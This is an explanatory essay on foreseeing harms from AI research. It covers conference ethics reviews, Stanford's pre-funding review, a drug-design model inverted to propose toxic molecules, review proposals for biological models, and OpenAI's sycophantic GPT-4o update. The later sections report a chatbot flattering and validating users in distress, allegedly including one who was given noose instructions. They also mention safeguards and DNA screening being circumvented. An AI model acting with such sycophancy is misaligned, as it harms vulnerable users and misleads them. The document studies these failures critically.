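The reviewers mostly asked authors to write more, recommending additions in 64 reviews and removals in six. In 49 reviews they wanted authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in 26 they wanted steps to reduce it. Some requests affected the research itself. One reviewer recommended dropping experiments that predicted whether people were attractive, and another persuaded a team to replace an image dataset that its creators had retracted.

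Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and were always willing to accept at least some of the advice. The process may have been less persuasive than this suggests, because the public reviews came almost entirely from accepted papers. Another 215 papers with ethics reviews were rejected, and their reviews stayed private. NeurIPS also checked that authors had kept their promises only when it had made acceptance conditional on them, which was rare.

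Authors pointed to benefits in 15 of the replies. When one team faced concerns that its technology could aid surveillance, it answered that the technology could also help people hold video calls in noisy places and help those who cannot speak to hold conversations. These are real benefits, but the team raised them to defend its work after someone had criticised it. If reviewers had asked about benefits from the start, they could have compared them with the harms before either side had a position to defend.

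### Why researchers seldom look ahead

Interviews help explain why the statements were so thin. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, from doctoral students to full professors. All did applied work that had led, or could lead, to systems for the public. All 20 said researchers should consider the unintended effects of their work, but none did so proactively. Ten said they did not spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none.

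Eighteen researchers recalled at least one project with unintended effects, and 13 of them had changed later research as a result, for instance by bringing in experts or abandoning an idea. One released a demonstration of a language system, expecting few people to try it. Members of the public sent it more than a million inputs meant to make it fail, and the researcher spent nights fixing it and answering critics on Twitter. Another changed research topic after reading comments on Reddit about a problem they had not considered.

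The researchers gave several reasons for not looking ahead:

- They knew of no established method for doing it, and many felt they lacked the training.
- Universities reward frequent publication, and time spent on possible effects delays the next paper.
- Some thought that a project meant to do good needed less scrutiny.
- Some thought their work was too far from a finished product to matter.
- Some relied on their university's institutional review board, a committee that protects people who take part in experiments. US rules bar these boards from considering effects on wider society.

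Only the first of these reasons is mainly about the difficulty of prediction. The others concern incentives or beliefs about whose job it is, and a better forecasting technique would do little to change them. One participant had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. The participant had not anticipated this, though the funder presumably had. The participant accepted it because "that is kind of why they were funding us".

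The interviews cover a small group of researchers at well-funded universities, and people who agree to discuss this subject probably care about it more than most. Researchers elsewhere may think even less about the future effects of their work. Two participants discovered unintended effects only after publication and found they could not add a warning to the paper without retracting it or contributing substantial new research. Other researchers could then read the paper without learning about those effects.

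### Reviewing projects before they get funding

Stanford University created an Ethics and Society Review that takes place before research begins. In 2021, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the review, described its first year. Researchers who applied to a large AI grant programme at the university had to add a statement of the risks their project could pose to society and their plans for reducing them. After the programme had judged the proposals on their merits, a panel of academics from several disciplines read the risk statements and could ask for changes. Researchers received no money until they had completed the process, which gave them a stronger reason to take part.

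The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year. It most often raised possible harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, dual use, and unrepresentative data. In a survey of the researchers, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

Changing the design of research is a much better result than adding a paragraph to a finished paper. But the 58% figure is self-reported, with no comparison group, and the researchers may have wanted to stay on good terms with a programme that funded them. A changed design also doesn't prove that the review prevented any harm. Still, the result supports the interviews' suggestion that researchers will consider effects on society when someone requires it early and can withhold something they want.

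The Stanford procedure also judges benefit and risk separately, since the grant programme assesses a project's value and the panel assesses its dangers. This may reduce how much enthusiasm for a project lowers people's estimates of its risks. But the procedure works only where researchers need the university's money. About 39% of the 2020 NeurIPS papers had at least one author from industry, and a company that pays for its own research faces no such review unless it sets one up itself.

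### Guesswork, hype and formality

The evidence best supports the objection that statements become a formality. Several of the interviewed researchers saw them as superficial, or as something to write to get published. Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey in which the vast majority of authors spent less than two hours on theirs. Jessica Hullman, in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, notes that ICML, another leading conference, supplied a ready-made text for authors with little to add. Authors who use it acknowledge many possible consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

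Hullman, who worked on two of the studies of NeurIPS statements, doubts that people trained to solve technical problems can write well about social ones at the last minute. She suggests that they instead cite what specialists have written about the dangers of similar work, as they would cite other related research. A reader replied that authors would then copy the same few citations from one another, even if the cited papers were poor or outdated. The reader also proposed randomly exempting half the papers from the statement requirement and checking a year later whether the two groups differ. This experiment could show whether the requirement changes what researchers do next, but effects on society would be much harder to trace to a single paper.

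The objection that ethics reviews are a formality is weaker against the Stanford review, because its panel could reply and the grant depended on the outcome. The objection also doesn't apply to every NeurIPS author. Theory researchers had explicit permission to opt out, but 75% still made some attempt at a statement, and some authors in the survey valued the thinking it required.

Other critics call these predictions guesswork. They are right about sweeping forecasts of how a technology will change society, because the result also depends on laws, businesses and habits. But narrower claims are easier to support. Researchers can take a plausible extension of existing systems, assume that institutions stay much as they are, and ask which outcomes it would make more likely. For example, a researcher can predict that if a few large platforms supply most of the AI agents that carry out long tasks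 with little supervision, those platforms will gain power over their users. This doesn't require knowing how many people will use the agents. The prediction may prove wrong, but people can debate it using evidence, and it suggests something a developer could change.

OpenAI's worries about GPT-2 stayed within this limited horizon. Programming was also within it, but OpenAI left it off its list of benefits. Staying within the horizon makes predictions better founded, but researchers can still fail to think of some effects. The approach also helps less with systems very unlike present ones, or with a society that has changed a great deal by the time they arrive.

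The objection about hype is that warnings about powerful future systems help companies advertise them and draw attention away from harms that are already happening. Conditional claims avoid much of the first problem, because a researcher can describe what an ability would lead to without promising that it will arrive. None of these studies tested whether concern about the future reduces concern about the present. The NeurIPS statements show little sign of exaggerated fear. Authors who oversold their work usually did so by stressing its benefits, and one interviewed researcher noticed the same habit in grant applications.

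Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025), in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, think the dispute over accuracy misses the purpose of looking ahead, which is to prepare people to act. They divide the work into four steps:

1. **Planning:** the team decides whom to involve, which effects to consider and how it will respond to what it finds.
2. **Foresight:** it works out a range of possible effects, with help from outside specialists and the people affected.
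3. **Action and governance:** it reduces the harms, encourages the benefits and prepares for harms it cannot prevent. If too much risk remains, it considers stopping.
4. **Evaluation:** it examines how well it carried out the other steps.

One hypothetical example is a chatbot for American veterans who are waiting to see a mental health counsellor. A team that predicts only technical errors might only test the chatbot's answers. A team that also considers the hospital system might realise that managers could cite heavy use of the chatbot to justify cutting appointments with human counsellors. It could then ask for a commitment against such cuts before the launch, and monitor whether veterans still receive care in person.

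If the commitment works, the cuts never happen and the forecast looks wrong. The sociologist Robert Merton described such self-defeating predictions in 1936. Katzman and colleagues therefore want to judge a team by how it acted on its forecasts, not by whether they came true. This gives fair credit to a team that prevents a harm, but it also credits one that prepares carefully for a danger that never existed. The two look the same from the outside, just as a quiet year after the release of GPT-2 had several possible explanations. A team judged only on procedure can also treat it as a formality, as happened with many of the NeurIPS statements. Evaluators therefore need to examine outcomes too, preferably by comparing similar projects that did and did not go through the process.

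The four steps address a complaint, supported by strong evidence, that researchers name harms and then do nothing about them. Users of Farsight, Google's software for suggesting possible harms, also asked for advice on what to do next. The steps also allow researchers to consider benefits, which neither the 2021 NeurIPS checklist nor the Stanford risk statement covered. A general-purpose model provides only the benefits that people think to use it for, so a team that plans whom to consult about harms should also ask those people how they would want to use the model.

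## Risk and benefit reviews of AI models for chemistry and biology

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that looks for drugs for rare and infectious diseases, to speak about how people could misuse AI like its own. The company's researchers later wrote in a paper that "the thought had never previously struck us." King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes that paper.

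The company's software proposed new molecules and penalised any that it predicted would be toxic. To prepare the talk, the researchers changed it to reward toxicity instead. In under six hours, the software produced 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

### A harmful use close to the useful one

The software had to predict which molecules were poisonous to avoid them, and anyone with those predictions could also use them to find poisons. The company could not have removed this ability without losing the protection it gave patients from side effects.

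Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist at the company, said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the exercise "wasn't any different from something we had done before". He and his colleagues had already used the software to look for potential Alzheimer's drugs that act on the same target in the body as some nerve agents.

Evans (2022), who studies science and security at Harvard, notes that the researchers had technical knowledge from working with Ebola and neurotoxins. They attributed their failure to consider misuse to their training, since nobody teaches drug designers to consider it and machine-learning research does not require it. Evans also blames incentives and US government oversight of biology, which concentrated on lists of known pathogens. Work that combined AI and biology was not on any list, so it received little attention.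 He argues that new threats are most likely to come from the fields that security officials watch least.

The demonstration showed that someone could easily redirect the software, but not that the molecules would work as weapons. The researchers didn't make or test any of the molecules, so their toxicity was only a prediction, and some might have been impossible to make. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, points out that past weapons programmes repeatedly failed to do in practice what seemed possible in theory. She thinks regulation could be premature without evidence that the software would help someone build a weapon. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replies that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the work.

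This disagreement will be hard to settle, because nobody should run the experiment that would settle it. The researchers felt uneasy about what they had done and decided not to narrow down the list, even on a computer. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought they were right to stop once they had shown that the threat was possible.

### Why review a model before training it

The company learned of the danger after years of work on its models. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* that developers of some biological models should go through a risk and benefit review before training them. They use "biological models" to mean models that learn mainly from data such as genetic sequences and protein structures instead of ordinary text.

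Few developers of AI models for chemistry and biology take any precautions. Hanke and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Epoch AI of more than 1,100 biological models, of which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards against misuse. Most biological models pose no substantial risk and need no safeguards, so this figure makes the problem look worse than it is. The share of dangerous models that have safeguards would be more useful, but calculating it requires someone to decide which models are dangerous, and hardly anyone reviews the models.

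An early review has practical advantages. Developers can exclude sensitive data only before they train a model, and adding safeguards later usually costs more. Academics and companies also want to publish quickly once the work is finished. Many publish the model's weights, after which it is too late to add safeguards.

Reviewers can only judge an untrained model if they have some idea of what it will do. They often have one for narrow models, because the developers have a specific purpose in mind. EVEScape, for example, was designed from the start to predict which mutations would help a virus evade the immune system. Its developers could have discussed its use in vaccine planning and its potential for misuse before they wrote any code. A general-purpose chatbot may become able to help with weapons even though nobody intended it to, so its developers have to rely mainly on tests after training.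 Broad biological models, which learn from many kinds of genomes or proteins, are somewhere in between.

The need for such reviews is growing. According to the news site Common Dreams, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, who co-authored the proposal, wrote in *Science* in August 2026 that people could now compose viral genomes with generative AI but that there was no adequate governance for this.

### The five steps, applied to a vaccine model

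Suppose a university team wants to train a model that suggests small changes to vaccine proteins so that clinics without refrigerators can store the vaccines. The team plans to publish the model's weights.

The review begins only if the developers can reasonably expect the model to have a "capability of concern", such as helping someone make a virus spread more easily, or if they plan to train it on sensitive data. A proposed scale sorts biological data into five levels, from 0 to 4, and any data above level 0 would trigger a review. The vaccine team wants to include some viral proteins at level 1, so its model would need a review. If the team had planned to use only enzymes from baker's yeast, it could probably have started without one.

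Reviewers then estimate the risk. They consider how many dangerous abilities the model might have, how severe and likely each one is, and how many pathogens it would apply to. They also ask how sensitive the data are, whether other people could get them, and how open the release will be. A model gets a lower score if it would do no more than existing open ones, the same marginal-risk comparison that OpenAI and Thinking Machines made. Here the worry is that someone might use the model to make a harmful virus hardier. The reviewers consider this unlikely, because making a virus hardier takes much more than a stable protein, but they note that anyone could retrain the model once its weights are public.

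At the same time, reviewers estimate the benefit. They ask how many vaccine doses currently spoil, how soon the model could help, and how much better it would be than existing ways of stabilising vaccines. They also ask whether the team could achieve a similar benefit without the viral data.

The reviewers must next combine the two estimates into one judgement. Hanke and colleagues want a composite score with qualitative reasons, but they give no formula, and the choice of formula can change the result. The table gives invented scores out of ten for two versions of the vaccine model.

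| Version | Benefit | Risk | Benefit minus risk | Benefit divided by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With viral data | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Without viral data | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The version with viral data ranks higher if reviewers subtract the risk score from the benefit score, but lower if they divide benefit by risk. Neither calculation is correct, because a point of benefit and a point of risk do not measure the same thing, so the reviewers' written reasons matter more than either result.

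Finally, the reviewers recommend safeguards proportionate to the risk. The vaccine team could publish the version without viral data and let vetted vaccine laboratories use the fuller version on the university's servers. The team could also promise to keep the weights of both versions closed if the one without viral data turns out to work well on viruses that were not in its training data. Hanke and colleagues advise against building a model only as a last resort, when it would greatly help people misuse biology, offer few benefits and have no adequate safeguards.

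### Leaving out viral data

Some developers have left viral sequences out of a model's training data, an inexpensive safeguard that depends on early planning more than others do. They excluded some of these sequences for ESM3-open, a protein model, and Evo 2, which was trained on the genomes of many kinds of organism. Both models became worse at tasks that could help someone misuse viruses but still worked well overall.

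A finding that a model "still worked well overall" can hide losses for some users, as an overall accuracy figure did in face analysis. Here the losses fall mostly on people who work against viral disease. A researcher who studies plant enzymes may lose nothing, but one who wants to know which mutations a virus can tolerate, perhaps to design a longer-lasting vaccine, gets a worse tool.

Filtering dangerous data out of a model's training set gives limited protection. Users can restore much of the missing ability by training an open model further on the kind of data that was left out, and some methods get around the restriction without retraining. Filtering probably deters people with little skill or computing power more than it deters a well-equipped laboratory. In experiments on language models, filtering out dangerous text gave fairly durable protection, but the protection may not last as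 long in biological models.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can restrict its use and change the restrictions later. The developers of AlphaFold Server, which predicts the structures of proteins, explored screening requests and blocking a small number of viral proteins. They could lift such a block for a vetted vaccine laboratory, or extend it if they discovered a new danger. But restrictions can obstruct legitimate work. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that Anthropic found people getting around the biological safeguards and regional limits on its models. Anthropic described them as working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm.

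### What reviewers can count as a benefit

The benefit review is the least developed part of the proposal. Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to score the benefits of biological models, and that reviews of laboratory research have mostly focused on reducing risk. They suggest adapting a tool that RAND, an American research institute, proposed in 2025 for laboratory work. Reviewers using the tool consider whether a project could improve existing treatments and vaccines, lead to new ones, or help people diagnose, predict and monitor disease. They score each of these possible benefits on its effect on products reaching the market, how soon that effect would come, how mature the technology is, and how much it would improve on existing methods.

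Hanke and colleagues also want developers to show a clear near-term use in public health. The requirement guards against vague promises, but it puts distant benefits at a disadvantage. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of saving 1,000 lives in two years, and another has a 2% chance of saving 100,000 lives in 15 years. On average, the first would save 600 lives and the second 2,000. A reviewer would have to discount future lives by nearly 10% a year to prefer the first. Yet the second would do worse on speed and maturity, and its developers would struggle to describe the steps between the model and the patients.

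Reviews give no credit for benefits that nobody has thought of. This matters most for broad models, which other researchers may use for purposes the developers never considered, as programmers did with GPT-2.

Hanke and colleagues also apply different standards of proof to risk and benefit. They want reviewers to estimate risk on the assumption that the developers will achieve their technical goals, but they want developers to show how any benefit would come about and what would have to be true for that to happen. A higher standard for benefits may be reasonable when the harm could be a pandemic. But reviewers who assume technical success when they estimate risk should also assume it when they estimate benefit. Otherwise they will be comparing the dangers of a model that works with the benefits of one that might not.

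Reviewers can also overestimate benefits. In *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, Stańczak and Niazi (2026) examine four proteins that drive cancer and have long resisted drugs. They report that generative AI, which designs new molecules, had not yet contributed to any approved or clinically successful drug against these proteins, and that AI had not reduced the rate at which drugs fail in clinical trials. Reviewers should be as sceptical of predicted benefits as of predicted harms, because a promising molecule designed on a computer is still some way from being a medicine, just as the 40,000 molecules reported in 2022 were some way from being weapons.

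Conflicts of interest make overcounting benefits more likely. Developers know most about what a model could do, but they also want permission to build it. A company's own reviewers may prioritize a quick launch, and an academic who has to report her own model for review may not do so if she expects to lose funding. Outside funders have less to gain from a particular model, but often lack the expertise to challenge a hopeful forecast. A developer risks nothing by writing that a model "could enable new therapies", and normally nobody checks years later whether it did.

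Hanke and colleagues suggest having at least two independent reviewers for each case and keeping an anonymous register of past decisions. If the register also recorded the benefits developers promised, reviewers could later compare them with what happened. Assigning the parallel reviews of benefit and risk to different people would also help keep enthusiasm for a project from affecting both scores.

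### American and British policy in late 2026

US rules for dangerous biology mostly concern laboratory work. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains the purpose of a policy that the White House approved on 20 July 2026 to replace one from 2024. The policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a biological agent more harmful in specified ways and could seriously damage society.

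Projects that might unintentionally produce such results need a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan to prevent them. The training provider CITI Program says a single independent body will review these projects, normally within 90 days, and advise the funding agency, which makes the final decision.

The White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences research mostly does not cover AI models. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy does not prohibit "purely computational" research, even the design of new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" is involved, such as an institution in a country the government distrusts. The policy applies once a researcher plans to make or modify a dangerous agent that came out of such work. The White House will also convene a group to monitor AI in biology. The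 2024 policy had recommended voluntary reviews for computer models that directly enable the design of especially dangerous agents.

One can reasonably argue that review should begin with laboratory work, since a design on a computer can't infect anyone. This approach works well if the person who trains the model and the person who makes the biological agent are both in federally funded research. But if a developer publishes the weights, someone with no federal funding can use the model without ever facing a review.

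A second American policy, released on 5 November 2026, covers part of the process of turning a design into a physical agent. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers that check both customers and orders. The Congressional Research Service notes that the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on developers of AI models. The checks need constant maintenance, because researchers have shown that AI can redesign proteins so that screening software fails to recognise them. They also showed that the software could be patched, and the redesigned proteins were not active enough in laboratory tests.

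Britain's policy covers computational work more directly, but relies more on researchers to judge their own projects. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, revised its policy partly because of advances in AI and changed the questions in its funding applications, according to its *How BBSRC and MRC manage risks of research misuse*. Its *Statement on research with potential misuse risk* distinguishes research that people might misuse from ambitious research that funders call "high risk" only because it may fail. Hanke and colleagues report that the statement names AI tools for work on pathogens and toxins, and encourages researchers to seek independent advice to ensure that benefits "significantly outweigh the risks". They found no further information on how UKRI puts this into practice. Like Stanford's ethics review, the British system has less power over companies that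 fund their own research.

### Delay and disputed triggers

Even a fairly accurate trigger would delay many harmless models. Suppose 20 of 1,000 planned models are dangerous, and the trigger catches 18 of them along with 5% of the rest. Reviewers would then examine 67 models, 49 of them harmless. If each review takes 90 days, the combined delay to the harmless projects is about 12 years. If a quick first check can clear them in a week each, the combined delay is less than one year.

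Such delays can harm health. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that 40 American laboratory projects would stay suspended under the new policy. The government suspended them in 2025 over possible gain-of-function risks. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology warns in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the policy's broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. For AI models, Hanke and colleagues worry that slow compulsory reviews could push development to places with weaker oversight. They would start with voluntary reviews and make them compulsory only if they prove useful and practical.

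Triggers also have to be clear enough for different people to apply them consistently. The American policy moved away from lists of pathogens towards judging the possible consequences of the research. The government calls this a single clear standard, but SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules find the wording vague. The Huxiu article quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who supports tighter oversight but thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict.

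People can apply a list consistently, but, as Evans complained, it misses threats that nobody has added to it. A rule about consequences can cover new threats, but experts disagree about what a researcher could "reasonably anticipate". Hanke and colleagues use both approaches, since their data trigger works like a list and their capability trigger depends on judgement. The American policy adds a check on researchers' own judgement by letting the review body audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which they say their projects raise no concern. Researchers who make a deliberately false declaration can lose their funding.

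An audit can find researchers who conceal a danger, and perhaps some who overlook one. But the proposed review would probably have missed the drug-discovery company, because the review's triggers concern biological models and pathogens that could cause pandemics, and the company designed small molecules. Extending the capability trigger to chemistry might not have helped, because the researchers could not have reported a danger that had never occurred to them. A trigger based on toxicity data would have covered the company without requiring its researchers to recognize the danger, but it would also have covered many other drug developers that use such data to keep patients safe.

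## The safety review that missed a fault in GPT-4o

Unlike the drug designers, OpenAI missed a danger it had already written down. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The chatbot began to flatter people and endorse their doubts, anger and impulses, behavior that AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic.

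Some of the replies were silly, as when a user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and ChatGPT said the idea had potential. Other replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technology officials, describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking so clearly.

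### What each test could detect

OpenAI wanted the GPT-4o update to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, and expected users to find the change fairly subtle. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review in unusual detail.

Automated tests measured the model's math, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

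Staff who knew the Model Spec well then spent time talking to the model. OpenAI informally calls these trials "vibe checks". An experienced tester can notice a problem that nobody has written a test for, but may struggle to say how serious it is. Testers are also unlikely to talk to the model for hours a day over several weeks, as a lonely person might.

OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users. A sycophantic model's victim is often its own user, who isn't trying to break any rule. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. Those tests could catch a bad reply to an obvious question, but not necessarily a habit of agreeing with everything. OpenAI did measure false statements and deception, but mainly to track progress rather than to stop launches.

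Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. It looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired replies, and how much they used the chatbot. These measures could show whether most people liked the update, but not whether it was good for them.

An average rating can also hide severe harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 typical users would include about seven such people. If the update made all seven worse, the average rating would barely change, and some of them might even give the update a thumbs-up.

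### How approval caused the fault and then hid it

OpenAI refines its models with reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

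Ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer agreement to a better answer. Suppose a candid reply scores 8 for quality and 6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If approval makes up 20% of the reward and quality the rest, the candid reply scores higher, 7.6 to 5.8. If approval makes up 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.4 to 6.8, and training will encourage flattery.

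A user trial that counts only approval would favour the flattering reply by 9 to 6, whatever the weights in training. OpenAI's trial was a poor check on this fault because it measured much the same user approval that had helped cause it, and more participants would not have solved the problem. The trial was also OpenAI's main evidence that the update would benefit people, so the company was treating approval as benefit.

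Ratings were probably only one cause. OpenAI believes several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

OpenAI first explained the fault publicly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help with people who enjoy flattery for a day and then tire of it, but it will help less with someone who becomes dependent on the chatbot, since that person may stay satisfied for months.

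### The decision to launch

Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether their subjective impressions were reason enough to withhold an update that had good test results. It launched the update because the trial users liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees about this and related events. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that trial users preferred the version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered users and did too much to keep them talking. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

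OpenAI gives a milder account, saying that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. If the testers named the problem, OpenAI could have tested for it before the launch, whereas a vague unease would have given it little to investigate. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

The developer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and the user trial over the experts (Willison 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment on the company's post). He is right about this case, but a company that blocked every update a tester disliked would also withhold many good ones.

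The weight an objection deserves depends on how often testers are right. If, for example, 10% of updates have a serious fault in behaviour, and testers object to 80% of those and to 20% of the sound ones, an objection raises the probability of a fault from 10% to about 31%. High scores in mathematics should not lower that probability, because a model that flatters users can still be good at mathematics. The test results and the experts' impressions concerned different qualities of the model, so they did not really conflict.

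A 31% chance of a fault justifies a short delay to look for it, though it may not justify abandoning an update. OpenAI described its choice as whether to launch or withhold the update, but it could also have kept the old version running while it wrote a few dozen prompts that invited flattery and compared the two versions' replies.

### A quick but partial withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained in public, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

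The restored version, known internally as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI called GG's behaviour more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI had only begun to measure sycophancy. An older version would have flattered people less, but the company did not want to lose GG's measurable gains in mathematics, science and coding.

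On 2 May OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user trial looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch.
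- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The promise to block launches in response to qualitative warnings addresses the April decision most directly. But OpenAI did not specify how strong a warning has to be, so a manager who wants to launch can still judge a warning too weak. Outsiders also had few ways to check whether the company kept its promises. At the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

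### A use OpenAI had seen before

OpenAI also attributed its mistake to people's growing use of ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which the company had seen much less of a year earlier and had not made a main focus of its safety work. Flattery matters more when someone is deciding whether to leave a partner or stop taking a drug than when they are asking for help with a spreadsheet. By then 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even an uncommon use involved many people.

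Some employees had expected this use. In 2020 OpenAI supplied its language model to Replika, an app in which people create chatbot friends, and some users wrote on online forums that they relied on their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbingly detailed guidance. Her colleagues disagreed over whether to restrict the app or let adults do as they wished. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger told the Times that some of the later harm to users had been foreseen.

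OpenAI was therefore aware of the danger, at least as an organisation, but it failed to notice how common the use had become. A company that relies on learning from real use has to look for uses it did not plan. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for distress.

Georgetown Law also points to cuts in OpenAI's safety staff and to a Financial Times report that the company had reduced the time and money for safety testing. Ten days before the launch, OpenAI dropped "mass manipulation" from the dangers it assesses before releasing a model. These changes raise doubts about the company's priorities, but they do not fully explain the mistake. Some testers noticed a problem, and the existing safety tests would not have measured flattery even if OpenAI had spent more time on them.

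### Benefit and harm to people in distress

The strongest evidence of serious harm comes from individual cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. Journalists look for such cases, so the number is weak evidence of how often they happen. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* cautions that "AI psychosis", a popular name for these crises, is not a formal diagnosis and that the evidence is anecdotal.

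OpenAI's figures cover far more people but do not establish a cause. From a sample of conversations analysed after August 2025, the company estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. It also estimated that 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million. Some of these people would have been ill or lonely without a chatbot. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who used different versions of it or did not use it.

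An earlier study has the same weakness. In autumn 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

Chatbots may also help people in distress. *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* cites a peer-reviewed study in which 3% of the chatbot users interviewed reported, without being asked, that the chatbot had prevented them from attempting suicide. The researchers collected the data in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and nobody can check what these users would otherwise have done. Still, some people might die if a developer made its chatbot refuse all talk of suicide.

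Later models suggest that OpenAI did not have to choose between safety and usefulness. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, agreed with users less readily and challenged delusions. Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families on media, worked with psychiatrists at a Stanford University laboratory to compare the two models. Nina Vasan, the laboratory's director, found that GPT-5 was better at recognising mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition instead of only suggesting a crisis line. It still missed harmful patterns over a long conversation.

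Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. In October, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and circulated a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Both the complaint and the target push a developer back towards measuring success by users' approval.

The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide that April. He had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, so the update of 25 April cannot have started the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but also discouraged him from telling his family and explained how to tie a noose. After the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) reports that the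 case is to go before a jury.

Other plaintiffs followed in 2026, and what they describe remains allegation:

- A mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's suicide (CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*).
- A man with bipolar disorder alleges that it encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide (Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*).
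- The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that it designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).
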